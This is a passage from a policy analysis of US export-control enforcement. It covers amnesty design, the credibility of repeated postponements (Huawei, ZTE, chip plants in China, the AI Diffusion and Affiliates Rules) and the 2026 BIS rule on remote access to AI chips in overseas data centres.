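An export control amnesty makes sense only where many firms have misread the same unclear rule. The US controls on foreign-made goods are a plausible candidate, since both Bosch and Applied Materials got them wrong despite having compliance departments. BIS would have to publish the correct reading on the day the amnesty opened and cover only shipments made before that day, so that firms could not make new prohibited sales and rely on the amnesty to excuse them. It should also require firms to give up their profit on the sales it covers. Otherwise they would end up better off than competitors that read the rule correctly and turned the business down.

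Detection also has to become more likely after the amnesty, and firms have to believe that it will. The table uses the earlier example of the $10 million shipment, where getting caught costs $80 million and reporting costs $1 million plus the fine. The chance of detection is now 5 per cent, and BIS says new tools will raise it to 15 per cent.

| How likely the firm thinks it is that BIS will deliver | Chance of detection as the firm sees it | Average cost of silence | Highest fine at which reporting pays |
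|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | $4 million | $3 million |
| 25% | 7.5% | $6 million | $5 million |
| 50% | 10% | $8 million | $7 million |
| 100% | 15% | $12 million | $11 million |

If the firm fully believes BIS, it will report under the ordinary halved fine of $10 million, and no amnesty is needed. If it does not believe BIS at all, the fine has to fall to $3 million before it will report. Gerlach found that an agency that cannot commit to investigating gets everyone to report only if the penalty is zero. An amnesty is therefore most useful between these extremes, when the new tools exist but firms are not yet sure they work. Before offering one, BIS should demonstrate the tools, preferably by using them to catch a violator.

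To receive amnesty, a firm should have to give BIS full information: every buyer and middleman, the serial numbers, the last known location of the goods and the supporting documents. A firm that leaves out a shipment it knew about should lose its protection for that shipment. BIS should also exclude firms already under investigation, because it would otherwise waive penalties in exchange for information it may get anyway.

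The hardest condition to justify is the exclusion of wilful violators. They may know the most about smuggling routes, and the IRS programmes were largely designed for people like them. But the IRS recovered unpaid tax, while an export amnesty is unlikely to recover the goods. If an exporter could knowingly arm a foreign military and then clear its record, others would sell first and wait for an amnesty. Wilful violators can still use the Justice Department's standing policy, which gives them some reason to come forward without promising forgiveness.

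The exclusion will also deter some honest firms that are unsure what an old email might show. BIS could reassure them by promising that if a firm reports in good faith and then turns out to have had a dishonest manager, it will get the ordinary terms for voluntary disclosure and not be treated as if it had been caught. Prosecutors would have to agree to this before the amnesty opened.

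## Keeping delay from becoming precedent

An amnesty does harm when firms expect another one, and so does postponing a rule when they expect another delay. A delay can outlast its purpose because firms change their beliefs about the government, because investments made in the meantime raise the cost of ending it, and because the law may protect those who relied on it.

### Promises that lose their appeal

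The best policy to announce can stop being the best one to carry out once people have responded to it. Economists call this time inconsistency, and the standard account is Kydland and Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). In one of its examples, a government wants nobody to build on a flood plain, so it announces that it will not pay for flood defences there. If people believe this, they build elsewhere and no defences are needed. But once enough houses stand on the plain, protecting them is better than letting them flood, and people who expect the government to do so build there anyway.

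Deadlines in export control can fail the same way. Suppose BIS announces that sales of spare parts for a foreign company's equipment will stop in 90 days, to get the equipment's owners to switch to another supplier. Stopping the sales does little harm if they switch, but if they don't, BIS has to choose between letting their networks fail and allowing another 90 days. The owners know this, and waiting becomes safer for each of them as more of them wait.

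### How firms read a postponement

A firm can't observe how strict the government is, but it can learn from whether the government enforces a new rule on time. Suppose the firm thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the government is strict. A strict government enforces on time with probability 0.9, and a lax one with probability 0.3. The firm then puts the chance of on-time enforcement at 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 0.78.

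Then the government postpones the rule. A strict government would have done this with probability 0.1 and a lax one with probability 0.7. By Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability after new evidence, the chance that the government is strict falls to

(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.36.

Repeating the calculation gives the following figures.

| Postponements so far | Chance that the government is strict | Chance of enforcement on the next date |
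|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| One | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| Two | 0.08 | 0.35 |
| Three | 0.01 | 0.31 |

If preparing for a rule costs a firm $1 million and being unprepared when the government enforces it costs $2 million, the firm prepares as long as it thinks enforcement is at least 50 per cent likely. It still prepares after one postponement, but not after two.

The firm also regains trust more slowly than it loses it. With these numbers, each postponement divides the odds that the government is strict by seven, while each on-time start triples them. After two postponements, the government would have to start four rules on time to restore the firm's initial level of trust.

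The reason for a postponement matters. Suppose BIS finds a drafting error that would block exports of hospital equipment, and even a strict government would then postpone the rule half the time. The chance that the government is strict falls only to 0.74, and the chance of enforcement next time is also 0.74. An agency with a good reason should therefore publish it in enough detail for firms to check.

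These probabilities are invented, and the model treats the government as one unchanging actor. An election can replace a strict government with a lax one or the reverse, so firms probably learn less from a postponement by the previous administration than from one by the current administration.

### Huawei's temporary licence

On 20 May 2019, BIS issued its temporary licence for dealings with Huawei, due to end on 19 August. It extended the licence five times, to 18 November, 16 February 2020, 1 April, 15 May and finally 13 August. The main reason, which hardly changed, was that small rural carriers in the United States had Huawei equipment in their networks and could not easily pay to replace it.

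More time alone could not have solved that problem. Congress set up a programme to pay for replacement in March 2020 but did not fund it until December, four months after the licence had expired. If the government had funded the programme first, it could have set one deadline and kept it.

The licence did end, however. When BIS extended it for the last time, it warned that it might narrow or drop the permissions after 13 August. A firm using the figures above would have put the chance of that at about 0.3 and would have been wrong. The government's policy on Huawei as a whole had changed, which a firm that counted only the extensions would have missed. In May, BIS had tightened the controls on chips made for the company, and it tightened them again four days after the licence expired.

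### ZTE's suspended penalty

An agency that suspends a penalty also promises to act later if the conditions are broken. In March 2017 the Chinese telecoms company ZTE settled charges that it had illegally shipped American equipment to Iran and North Korea. It agreed to penalties of up to $1.19 billion, and BIS suspended a seven-year denial of export privileges on condition that ZTE kept to the settlement.

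In April 2018 BIS found that ZTE had lied about disciplining the employees involved, and activated the denial. ZTE depended on American components, and within a month it had stopped its main operations. President Trump then announced that he was working with China's president, Xi Jinping, to get the company back into business. In June BIS replaced the denial with a new settlement. ZTE paid another $1 billion, put $400 million in escrow, replaced its board and senior managers, and accepted a compliance team chosen by BIS. ZTE could buy American goods again from 13 July.

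The new settlement was not lenient, since ZTE paid more than it had the year before. But it suggested to other large companies that the government would fine them heavily and not let them fail. The denial was too severe to keep in place once its effects on ZTE and its American suppliers were visible. Yet the settlement included another suspended denial, this time for ten years. A threat that BIS would be willing to carry out, such as a one-year denial for a single product line, would have been more credible.

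### Chip plants in China

Foreign companies' chip plants in China are the closest parallel to Kydland and Prescott's flood plain. When BIS restricted exports of chipmaking tools to China in October 2022, it gave the Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix and Taiwan's TSMC one-year authorisations to keep supplying their plants there. A year later it made the Korean companies' authorisations open-ended by granting their plants "validated end-user" status, which lets an approved site receive listed items without a licence for each shipment. TSMC's Nanjing plant received the same status in 2024.

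BIS later reversed course with its *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025), which was published on 2 September and took effect on 31 December. Miller & Chevalier count three plants that lost their validated end-user status under it, and TSMC's plant lost its status on the same day. The companies now need annual licences.

The plants continued to upgrade even though the date held. The US government said in 2025 that it did not intend to license technology upgrades, the Thai news site RYT9 (2026) reported. Yet *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades* (Wang, 2026) reports that both Korean companies are increasing equipment spending through 2027 at their Chinese plants, which make NAND, a type of memory that stores data when the power is off. Samsung said it was carrying out its upgrade in close cooperation with Washington, according to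 Kommersant's *Samsung и SK Hynix модернизируют свои китайские заводы по выпуску продвинутых чипов* (2026). It is unclear how much of the work uses American tools, so the upgrades do not prove that BIS abandoned its position.

SK Hynix also has an investment to offer in return. Its American subsidiary, Solidigm, plans to spend about $45 billion on two plants in Marcy, New York, according to TechSpot's *US export restrictions on China threaten SK Hynix's plans* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *World's most valuable memory chip maker to US* (2026) cites two people familiar with the matter who said SK Hynix had made its American investment conditional on a licence to install more American equipment at its plant in Dalian. The company denies seeking more capacity in Dalian, according to Radar Digital's *SK Hynix negotiates licenses in China for US project* (2026). In *US chip strategy can't succeed without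 South Korea*, Lee (2026) writes that the Commerce Department has been reluctant to agree because the tools could expand or upgrade production in China.

Such a delay is hard to end because continued investment in the plant raises the cost of cutting it off. Suppose a cutoff would bring security benefits worth $5 billion and cost allied companies and their customers $3 billion. The government should cut the plant off. But if the owner keeps investing for three years and the cost rises to $7 billion, the government should not, even though the security benefits haven't changed. An owner who understands this has a reason to invest as much as possible before the next decision.

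BIS could have limited the problem in 2022 by authorising only spare parts and replacement tools, enough to keep each plant at its existing output and technology. But a memory plant that stops improving soon loses customers, and some of them would go to Chinese rivals such as Yangtze Memory. That risk justifies permitting specific upgrades one at a time, with a stated limit, but not an open-ended authorisation. Annual licences make this possible, though they also bring the companies back to Washington every year with a new offer.

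### The AI Diffusion Rule

The AI Diffusion Rule took legal effect in January 2025. In May, shortly before firms had to comply with most of it, the Commerce Department dropped the rule and told its staff not to enforce it. The department left it in the regulations for another eighteen months, until BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded it on 19 November 2026. BIS stated there that the rule had "never been enforced".

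Leaving the AI Diffusion Rule on the books without enforcing it confused exporters because the rule had absorbed an older requirement. Since November 2023, exporters had needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the chips were going to a third country. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* explains that the rule moved this requirement, for the most powerful chips, into its own worldwide licensing provision. When BIS stopped enforcing the rule, exporters could not be sure whether they still needed a licence to send those chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia.

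BIS answered on 31 May 2026, more than a year later, that it did. A spokesperson said the requirements had "been in place since 2023" (Quartz, 2026). Administration officials disputed that there had ever been a gap, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026). Nobody has published a count of the chips exported this way, but MyInd's *US imposes restrictions on shipment of chips to Chinese entities outside China* cites one anonymous industry source who thought there might have been hundreds of thousands.

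The government did not try to undo the sales. BIS's May guidance let genuine data centre operators keep using and servicing the chips they had until further notice. It also referred exporters to the agency's self-disclosure procedure, so sellers had to consider whether to disclose their sales. Greenberg Traurig's *'Enforcement Pause' Has Limits* describes this referral as a possible sign of closer enforcement.

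BIS could have avoided most of this in May 2025 with one sentence listing the older requirements it would still enforce. It could also have rescinded the rule promptly. The eventual rescission was only partial. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS kept the rule's worldwide reach over foreign-made advanced chips and one of its licence exceptions.

### The Affiliates Rule

BIS's Affiliates Rule was in force for about six weeks before the stay began on 10 November 2025. The rule was due to return automatically a year later. In mid-2026, Miller & Chevalier was advising companies to use the pause to check who owned their customers.

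On 23 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the trade truce with China would run until 10 January 2027, according to ChinaTechNews' *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026). Companies could guess that BIS would extend the stay too, but it did not file the extension until 5 November, four days before the stay was due to end. Until then, a cautious company had to prepare for the rule to apply.

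BIS also did not use the year to improve the rule. In the November notice, it said it had not considered the public comments and would leave them for later rulemaking. As of early December, it does not appear to have announced what will happen after 10 January.

After two postponements, the firm in the earlier example would put the chance of enforcement at 0.35. But because the stay has followed the truce, a company preparing for January should ask whether the truce will last, rather than rely on a general impression of how strict BIS is. Bessent said Washington was open to either continuing the existing arrangement or making a larger deal, and either could bring another extension.

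### When past tolerance is a defence

American agencies have wide freedom not to enforce their rules. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners sentenced to death asked the Food and Drug Administration to act against the use of lethal injection drugs that it had not approved for that purpose. The agency refused, and the Supreme Court held that courts generally cannot review such refusals. The Court left open whether they can review a general policy so extreme that the agency abandons its legal duties.

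The Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) concluded that such a blanket decision is itself a rule, which the department had to submit to Congress before it could take effect. The department argued that it was only explaining how it would use its discretion, but GAO rejected this because the announcement covered everyone and in practice suspended the licensing requirements. GAO's decision changed little, since GAO cannot make BIS enforce anything, as Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026) point out in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*. But it meant that exporters were relying on an announcement of doubtful legal force.

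An agency with discretion not to enforce a rule can usually resume enforcing it. An exporter has no defence merely because BIS ignored the same conduct in the past or has not yet punished a competitor for it, but may have one if the government misled it about what the law required.

*Exxon Mobil v. Mnuchin* (2019) is the most relevant case. In May 2014, Exxon signed eight documents with the Russian oil company Rosneft, whose head, Igor Sechin, signed on its behalf. Sechin was personally under US sanctions, but Exxon was allowed to do business with Rosneft. Officials had publicly said the sanctions were aimed at Sechin's personal dealings. The Treasury fined Exxon $2 million in 2017, and a federal court in Texas cancelled the fine because Exxon had not had fair notice that accepting Sechin's signature was illegal. Constitutional due process requires such notice before the government punishes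 anyone.

The Supreme Court had drawn a similar line in *United States v. Pennsylvania Industrial Chemical Corporation* (1973). Prosecutors had charged the company with discharging waste into a river, and the Court let it argue that official regulations had misled it into thinking the law covered only waste that obstructed ships. The government's earlier failure to prosecute would not have been enough to support this defence.

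The AI Diffusion Rule provides three examples of how these principles might apply. In each, an exporter sells advanced chips to a customer in Malaysia without a licence.

| Customer and date | Likely strength of the defence |
|---|---|
| Malaysian-owned company, July 2025 | Strong, because BIS had announced that it would not enforce the requirement |
| Subsidiary of a Chinese company, July 2025 | Arguable, because the older requirement sat inside the unenforced rule |
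| Subsidiary of a Chinese company, July 2026 | Very weak, because BIS had published its interpretation |

For the July 2025 sale to the Chinese subsidiary, the exporter's own records could decide the matter. The exporter has a case if it sincerely read the announcement as covering the sale, but an internal email showing that its lawyers thought the 2023 requirement still applied would mean it was not misled. After May 2026, even ignorance of the customer's Chinese parent may not help, because, as Hogan Lovells notes, the requirement in its new place applies regardless of what the exporter knew.

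Pillsbury observed after the GAO decision that companies could argue they had relied on the announcement, but that the five-year limitation period left them exposed. Even with a good defence, a company could therefore face penalties until July 2030 for a sale made in July 2025. BIS has done nothing to suggest that it will pursue the Malaysian-owned customer's supplier, and it could remove the doubt by promising in writing not to.

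The law does much less for a company that wants a delay to continue. When most agencies change course, courts can require them to consider people who invested in reliance on the old policy. The Supreme Court blocked the government's 2017 attempt to end protection for immigrants brought to the country as children partly because officials had not done this. That requirement comes from the Administrative Procedure Act, but Congress exempted most export control decisions from the act's provisions on judicial review, public comment and delayed effective dates. Samsung could therefore hardly have used the act to overturn the loss of its authorisation. It could still have made a constitutional claim, but fair notice only protects a company from punishment for what it has already done and does not guarantee that the permission will last.

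The exemption also means that BIS can end a delay as easily as it extends one, so legal obstacles rarely explain repeated extensions. BIS can further weaken reliance claims by stating in each temporary permission that the permission may end early and that investments made under it will not justify renewal. When BIS ends a period of tolerance, it should announce the date from which it will penalise violations, and it should not penalise earlier conduct unless the firm knew it was breaking the law.

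### Delays that ended on time

Some delays do end when they are supposed to.

| Delay | First end date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei's temporary licence | 19 August 2019 | Five extensions, ended 13 August 2020 |
| Chips already in production for Huawei | 14 September 2020 | Ended on time |
| Korean chip plants' first authorisations | October 2023 | Became open-ended, then annual licences from 2026 |
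| Due Diligence Rule for chip factories | Late January 2025 | Ended on time |
| Most of the AI Diffusion Rule | 15 May 2025 | BIS never enforced the rule |
| Stay of the Affiliates Rule | 9 November 2026 | Extended to 10 January 2027 |

In January 2025, the outgoing administration published the AI Diffusion Rule and, within a day of it, the Due Diligence Rule, which tightened checks on who designs and orders advanced chips. According to Miller & Chevalier, parts of the Due Diligence Rule had a two-week compliance delay, and the rule remains in effect. The compliance delays for both rules were still running when the new administration took office on 20 January, so the change of president cannot by itself explain why only the Due Diligence Rule survived.

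The length of the delay probably mattered. Opponents of the AI Diffusion Rule had four months to lobby a new administration before firms had to comply, while opponents of the Due Diligence Rule had days. The AI Diffusion Rule also affected most of the world and angered allied governments, so BIS might have dropped it even with a shorter delay. BIS also used a short delay for its 2024 chip controls, which took effect on 2 December with a compliance date of 31 December for some items, according to Squire Patton Boggs. BIS does not appear to have moved that date.

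The window for Huawei's chips lasted 120 days, so a delay does not have to be very short to end on time. Unlike the delay for the rural carriers, it covered a task that would finish, since TSMC could complete the chips already in its factory and then stop. BIS could also enforce the September deadline without putting anyone's phone service at risk.

Automatic expiry makes less difference than one might expect. The Affiliates Rule would have returned without any action by BIS, but BIS acted to stop it. Expiry clauses are still worth having because they force officials to decide whether to extend a delay, though they don't make extending it difficult.

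Six cases cannot establish a general rule, and several of these differ in more than one way. They do suggest that before granting a delay, BIS should ask what will be easier when the delay ends than when it begins. If nothing will be, BIS should either solve the underlying problem or put the rule into effect. It should also set milestones, such as replacing a third of the equipment every six months, and extend the deadline only for firms that meet them, so that a firm can't get more time by doing nothing.

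Kydland and Prescott proposed binding the government to a fixed rule. Congress could, for example, allow BIS one extension of up to six months, after which it would have to enforce the rule or formally rescind it. A law that forbade any delay would have forced the new administration to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, which it considered harmful. A one-extension limit would have let it rescind the rule, while reducing the time the rule was legally in force but unenforced from eighteen months to at most six.

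### Suspensions as bargaining chips

A one-extension limit would also have complicated the trade truce, which supporters of the stay would consider a serious drawback. In their view, a suspended rule is useful because the government can restore it if the other side breaks its word. BIS would need longer to bring back a rule it had repealed, and keeping the rule in force would win no concessions.

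In return, China in November 2026 extended by two months its suspension of the wider rare earth controls it had announced in October 2025, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). People's Daily Online's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) reports that China also extended until 27 January the suspension of its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. These metals are used in chips and weapons, so this is a concession on security as well as trade.

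The gain is smaller if China adopted some of its restrictions to trade them away. BIS issued the Affiliates Rule at the end of September 2025, China widened its rare earth controls in October, and both governments then suspended these measures, which may have left each roughly where it started. *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (Ma, 2026) cites Chinese experts who urge Washington to stop using new restrictions as leverage. The article appeared in Chinese state media, but the complaint is a sign that Beijing sees at least some American controls as negotiable.

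A threat also loses value if nobody expects the government to carry it out. Suppose restoring the Affiliates Rule would cost China $10 billion. With the probabilities used earlier, the threat is worth $7.8 billion at the start and $3.5 billion after two postponements. This calculation overstates the loss if China is keeping its side of the bargain, because even a strict government would then extend the stay. But when Bessent announced the longer truce, he said China was meeting its commitment to buy soybeans but falling short on another agricultural pledge. The United States extended the truce anyway, which is closer to what a lax government would do.

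Suspension works best for rules that can be paused with little lasting loss of effect. The Affiliates Rule is a doubtful candidate because companies owned by listed parties can buy and store goods during a pause. A control on goods that buyers can stockpile should stay out of trade talks unless the concession is clearly worth more than what they will buy in the meantime. If the government suspends a rule, it should publish what the other side has to do and extend the suspension only if the other side does it. Exporters should also have to report sales that the suspended rule would have covered. For the Affiliates Rule, BIS would then know which companies bought during the pause and could restore the rule for the most worrying of them first.

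## Applying the rules to AI chips and data centres

With AI chips, the company that knows about a violation is often not the one that committed it. A chip goes from its designer to a server maker, then perhaps through a reseller to a data centre. The final user may be a cloud customer in another country who rents access to the chip. Diversion can happen at any of these steps, and each company sees only part of the route.

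### Who knows, and what they gain by reporting

| Company | What it can see | What it gains by reporting | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip designer | Orders, support requests, software updates | Little, unless it knew of the plan | A customer |
| Server maker | Serial numbers, delivery addresses, repairs | Leniency if its own staff took part | A large order |
| Reseller | The real buyer | A much smaller penalty | Most of its business |
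| Data-centre operator | Who rents the chips, and how many | Continued supply of American chips | A tenant |
| Cloud customer | What it does with the chips | Almost nothing if it is in China | Its access to the chips |

The companies that know most about chip diversion mostly have the least reason to disclose it. A reseller that arranged a diversion knows the buyer's name, but it may be little more than a rented office and could close within a week to avoid penalties. A chip designer would suffer badly from American penalties, but it usually has only suspicions and no violation of its own to disclose.

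Data centre operators are the most promising source of disclosures. They know their tenants, can't easily move their buildings, and will want the next generation of chips. BIS therefore has more leverage over them than over resellers, and its November 2026 rule on remote access uses that leverage.

### What the remote-access rule requires

Before November, a Chinese company that could not buy a restricted chip could often rent one abroad. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, traces this to a January 2009 advisory opinion in which BIS concluded that providing cloud computing capacity was not subject to the EAR. BIS reaffirmed that position in 2014.

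Under the new rule, a seller needs a licence to supply advanced AI chips if it knows they will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives certain companies access to a "significant" amount of computing power. These are companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. "Knowledge" in the EAR includes being aware that something is highly probable, so a seller cannot avoid the requirement simply by not asking. BIS will review applications case by case.

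"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). To get a chip's TPP, multiply the trillions of operations it can perform each second by the length, in bits, of the numbers it is working on. Nvidia's B200 performs about 4,500 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 36,000. The older H100 comes to about 15,800. (Nvidia often advertises figures twice as high, which assume that half the numbers are zeros. The TPP calculation leaves that out.)

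The threshold is therefore about 760 H100s or about 333 B200s (fewer than five of Nvidia's 72-chip racks). Fewer chips will be needed to reach it as they become more powerful, so the rule will get stricter with each generation unless BIS raises the threshold.

Large commercial deals are well above this level. *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* (Morales, 2026) describes how TikTok's Chinese owner used chips in Norway through the British cloud company Nscale. Two thousand B200s have a combined TPP of 72 million, six times the threshold.

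Some of ByteDance's capacity might not need a licence, because the rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos or products to show people. The exemption depends on what the tenant does with the chips, and an operator may have only the tenant's word for it. A company that both recommends videos and trains AI models could honestly claim the exemption for some of its chips and then use them for something else.

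Morrison Foerster explain that an operator also cannot stay below the threshold by spreading a tenant's chips across several buildings if those buildings are "linked", meaning they share work over a network as a single system. But a tenant could rent 300 B200s from each of ten unconnected operators. It would struggle to train one large model that way, though it could run finished models for its customers.

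The rule also covers changes of use after export. Suppose a Thai operator buys 1,000 B200s for local banks and rents them to a Chinese company two years later. The operator would then need a licence, and so would a new owner of the data centre, even one that had no part in the original purchase. Without this provision, an operator could name a harmless tenant when ordering the chips and replace that tenant once the chips arrived. But such a change is hard for BIS to spot, because no goods cross a border and nobody files a customs declaration. BIS will depend on operators and their staff to report it.

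Separately, sellers now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who the data centre's tenants are. BIS considers the risk of diversion in these five countries higher than normal, and the Commerce Secretary can add others. Chips for companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if BIS receives the required reports, which are monthly according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

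Making reports a condition of an exemption avoids part of the commitment problem, because BIS can act on a missing report without first discovering a violation. The drawback is that these reports cover American companies, which BIS evidently regards as the safest customers.

### An immediate start

The rule took effect on the day of publication, which gave buyers little chance to stockpile but also disrupted sales. On 17 November, Morales (2026) reported in *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* that Nvidia was telling customers they could face lawsuits for serving Chinese clients. Such a warning is easy for Nvidia to give and makes it harder for a customer to claim ignorance later.

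*Nvidia stops AI GPU shipments to Southeast Asia* (Morales, 2026) reports that by 26 November Nvidia had stopped shipping AI chips to the region, and that Dell, Super Micro and other server makers had been told to suspend deliveries to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia and Indonesia. If the halt includes deliveries to American-owned data centres, it goes further than the rule requires. Either way, lawful customers have to wait while suppliers work out who needs a licence. That delay is a real drawback of an immediate start, though probably an acceptable one for a product that buyers can stockpile.

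### Ninety days for existing tenants

BIS gave more time to data centres that were providing significant computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies, or others covered by the rule, before it was published. To continue, they must obtain a licence within 90 days of 19 November (by about 17 February 2027) or "face future export restrictions".

Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, describes the 90 days as available to companies with pending or ongoing chip sales, but BIS's text is narrower. An exporter that relied on Johnson's description could ship chips to Malaysia in December without the licence it needs.

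The window is well designed as a grace period in one respect. The chips are already in place, so the tenant gains at most three more months of computing and cannot use the time to stockpile chips. The operator gets time to find another tenant or put its case to BIS.

However, the operator has to obtain a licence within 90 days, not just apply for one. BIS's ordinary procedures allow up to 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the president, so an operator that applied on the first day could still miss the deadline. BIS should let an operator that filed a complete application on time continue until it gets an answer.

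The threat is also vague. "Future export restrictions" could mean that BIS would block the operator's next order or add the operator to the Entity List. BIS may have threatened to restrict future exports because it doubts that it can penalise the service itself. When an existing tenant keeps using a chip, the chip doesn't move, and BIS had long treated renting out computing power as outside the EAR.

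### Whether applying exposes past conduct

An application would have to show BIS who the tenant is and how much computing power it uses. If the operator's chips were exported without a required licence, the application could help BIS prove the violation.

It is disputed whether they should have had a licence. BIS calls the new requirement "a logical extension of existing controls", since exporters already needed a licence to send advanced chips for companies headquartered in China. Read broadly, that earlier requirement covered chips that a Malaysian operator bought to fill a Chinese tenant's order, because the chips were "for" the tenant. On a narrow reading it did not, because the operator was the customer and the tenant bought only a service, which the 2009 and 2014 opinions allowed. Wiley's lawyers conclude that, before November, US export controls did not bar data centres from providing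 this kind of remote access. Morrison Foerster call the rule's position on the legal status of earlier deployments "significant but contestable".

The operator's defence is strongest for the rental, because BIS had said in writing that such services were outside its rules. As in the Exxon case, a government will find it hard to punish a company it has misled about the law. The defence is weaker for the original sale of the chips, especially if the tenant chose them, paid for them in advance or signed a lease before the operator ordered them. In those cases, BIS could argue that the operator was buying on the tenant's behalf.

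A licence application does not count as voluntary disclosure of a violation, because licensing staff handle the application and a firm gets credit for disclosure only if the Office of Export Enforcement receives its report in time. The licensing staff could pass the application to that office, which might open an inquiry before the firm had sent any notice. An operator with doubts about its past purchases should therefore send the enforcement office a short initial notice on the day it applies, and also notify prosecutors if it sees signs of wilful conduct.

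The 90-day window is therefore not yet an amnesty, because BIS has not promised to forgive anything. BIS could easily make it one by promising not to seek penalties for earlier remote access that an operator describes fully in an application filed by 17 February, unless the operator knew it was breaking the law or was already under investigation. This would meet most of the conditions for a defensible amnesty, because the old rule was unclear, many companies may have read it the same way, and BIS has now published its own reading. The promise should also cover the purchase of the chips, which creates most of the operator's legal risk.

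### Apply, drop the customer or stay silent

An operator has three options before the deadline. In this example, whose figures are invented, the operator rents 1,000 B200s, three times the threshold, to a Chinese company and would make $40 million in profit from the rest of the contract. If it drops the tenant, it can make $25 million by renting the chips to others. Applying to BIS costs $1 million and has a 50% chance of success. If BIS refuses, the operator drops the tenant.

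If the operator stays silent and BIS finds out, the operator loses access to new American chips, which costs it $150 million. Applying may also lead BIS to investigate how the operator got its existing chips, and a resulting penalty case would cost the operator $60 million. The table shows the operator's average profit, in millions of dollars, for different estimates of that risk.

| Option | No risk from past purchases | 10% risk of a penalty case | 20% risk of a penalty case |
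|---|---|---|---|
| Apply | 31.5 | 25.5 | 19.5 |
| Drop the tenant | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Stay silent, 5% chance of detection | 32.5 | 32.5 | 32.5 |
| Stay silent, 15% chance of detection | 17.5 | 17.5 | 17.5 |

(For simplicity, only an operator that applies faces the risk of a penalty case over its past purchases.)

If detection is only 5 per cent likely, the operator stays silent even if its past purchases were lawful. At 15 per cent, it applies if the risk from its past purchases is low and drops the tenant if the risk is high. Dropping the tenant complies with the rule, but BIS learns nothing about the tenant. A promise about past conduct would therefore bring in applications from operators that would otherwise end the contract quietly, but it wouldn't affect operators that don't expect to be caught.

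If the operator is sure that BIS will refuse, it has no reason to apply, because applying is worth $24 million and dropping the tenant is worth $25 million. BIS therefore needs to grant some licences, or at least explain what it would accept. For example, it could cap the computing power a tenant may use, or allow a tenant to run finished models but not train new ones. BIS's past decisions may be a poor guide, since it says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule.

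Dropping the tenant would be very expensive for some operators. A Singapore subsidiary of ByteDance provided 73 per cent of Nscale's revenue in 2025, according to Morales. But Nscale could hardly stay silent, because it was preparing to sell shares in the United States. Although its main filings did not mention ByteDance directly, a supporting document listed the subsidiary as a significant customer. Companies in that position will probably apply or renegotiate, while a privately owned operator with one building and one tenant is much more likely to say nothing.

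### The Megaspeed investigation

Operators will judge the risk of not disclosing a violation partly by what has happened to others. They are most likely to have heard of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials suspect of passing Nvidia chips to China. Johnson cites reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia.

The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) published a timeline of the case in a joint statement on 16 November. Commerce began investigating in 2024, after its own monitoring detected suspicious activity, and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. The same month, BIS agents and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. As of early December 2026, no charges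 against Megaspeed appear to be public.

A week before the statement, *The New York Times* reported that Commerce had stopped its investigation after Nvidia's top lawyer contacted the agents. The lawyer emailed them in August 2025, according to Stanciuc's (2026) summary of that report, *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in*. He wrote that Jeff Kessler, the head of BIS, had given Nvidia permission to get in touch about the case. The agents declined a meeting and forwarded the emails to Kessler. Some officials thought the contact broke procedure and could taint the case, and the Justice Department asked Commerce to pause its work.

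A Commerce official told the newspaper that Kessler had replied that the agents should handle the case strictly by the book. In the joint statement, the departments said they wanted to correct "inaccurate information circulating in public reporting", but did not identify it. They presented the Justice Department's lead role as the next step after the June inspection, gave no date for the handover and did not mention the emails. The dispute is about what prompted the pause at Commerce, which is not suspicious in itself, since prosecutors often want to control a criminal case.

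Even if everyone acted properly, a slow case weakens the incentive to report. In the example of the $10 million shipment, reporting costs $11 million and getting caught costs $80 million. If the $80 million comes four years later and the company discounts future costs at 10 per cent a year, it is equivalent to about $55 million today. The company then reports only if its chance of detection is at least 20 per cent, up from 14 per cent. Outsiders also can't tell a slow investigation from an abandoned one, and some will assume the case has been dropped.

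A contested inquiry may do more damage than a slow one. Other large suppliers have now read that a company's lawyer could write to investigators and cite the head of the agency. BIS could limit the harm by requiring senior officials to record every outside contact about an open case, and by publishing the record when the case closes. It could also announce when it refers a case to prosecutors, if this would not alert anyone unaware of the investigation.

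The case may still frighten Megaspeed's competitors, because the company lost its supply of Nvidia chips without being charged or fined. Few things are worse for a business that rents out computing power than losing its main supplier. The government can also point to the seventeen defendants it has charged in six semiconductor smuggling investigations under the current administration, according to the joint statement.

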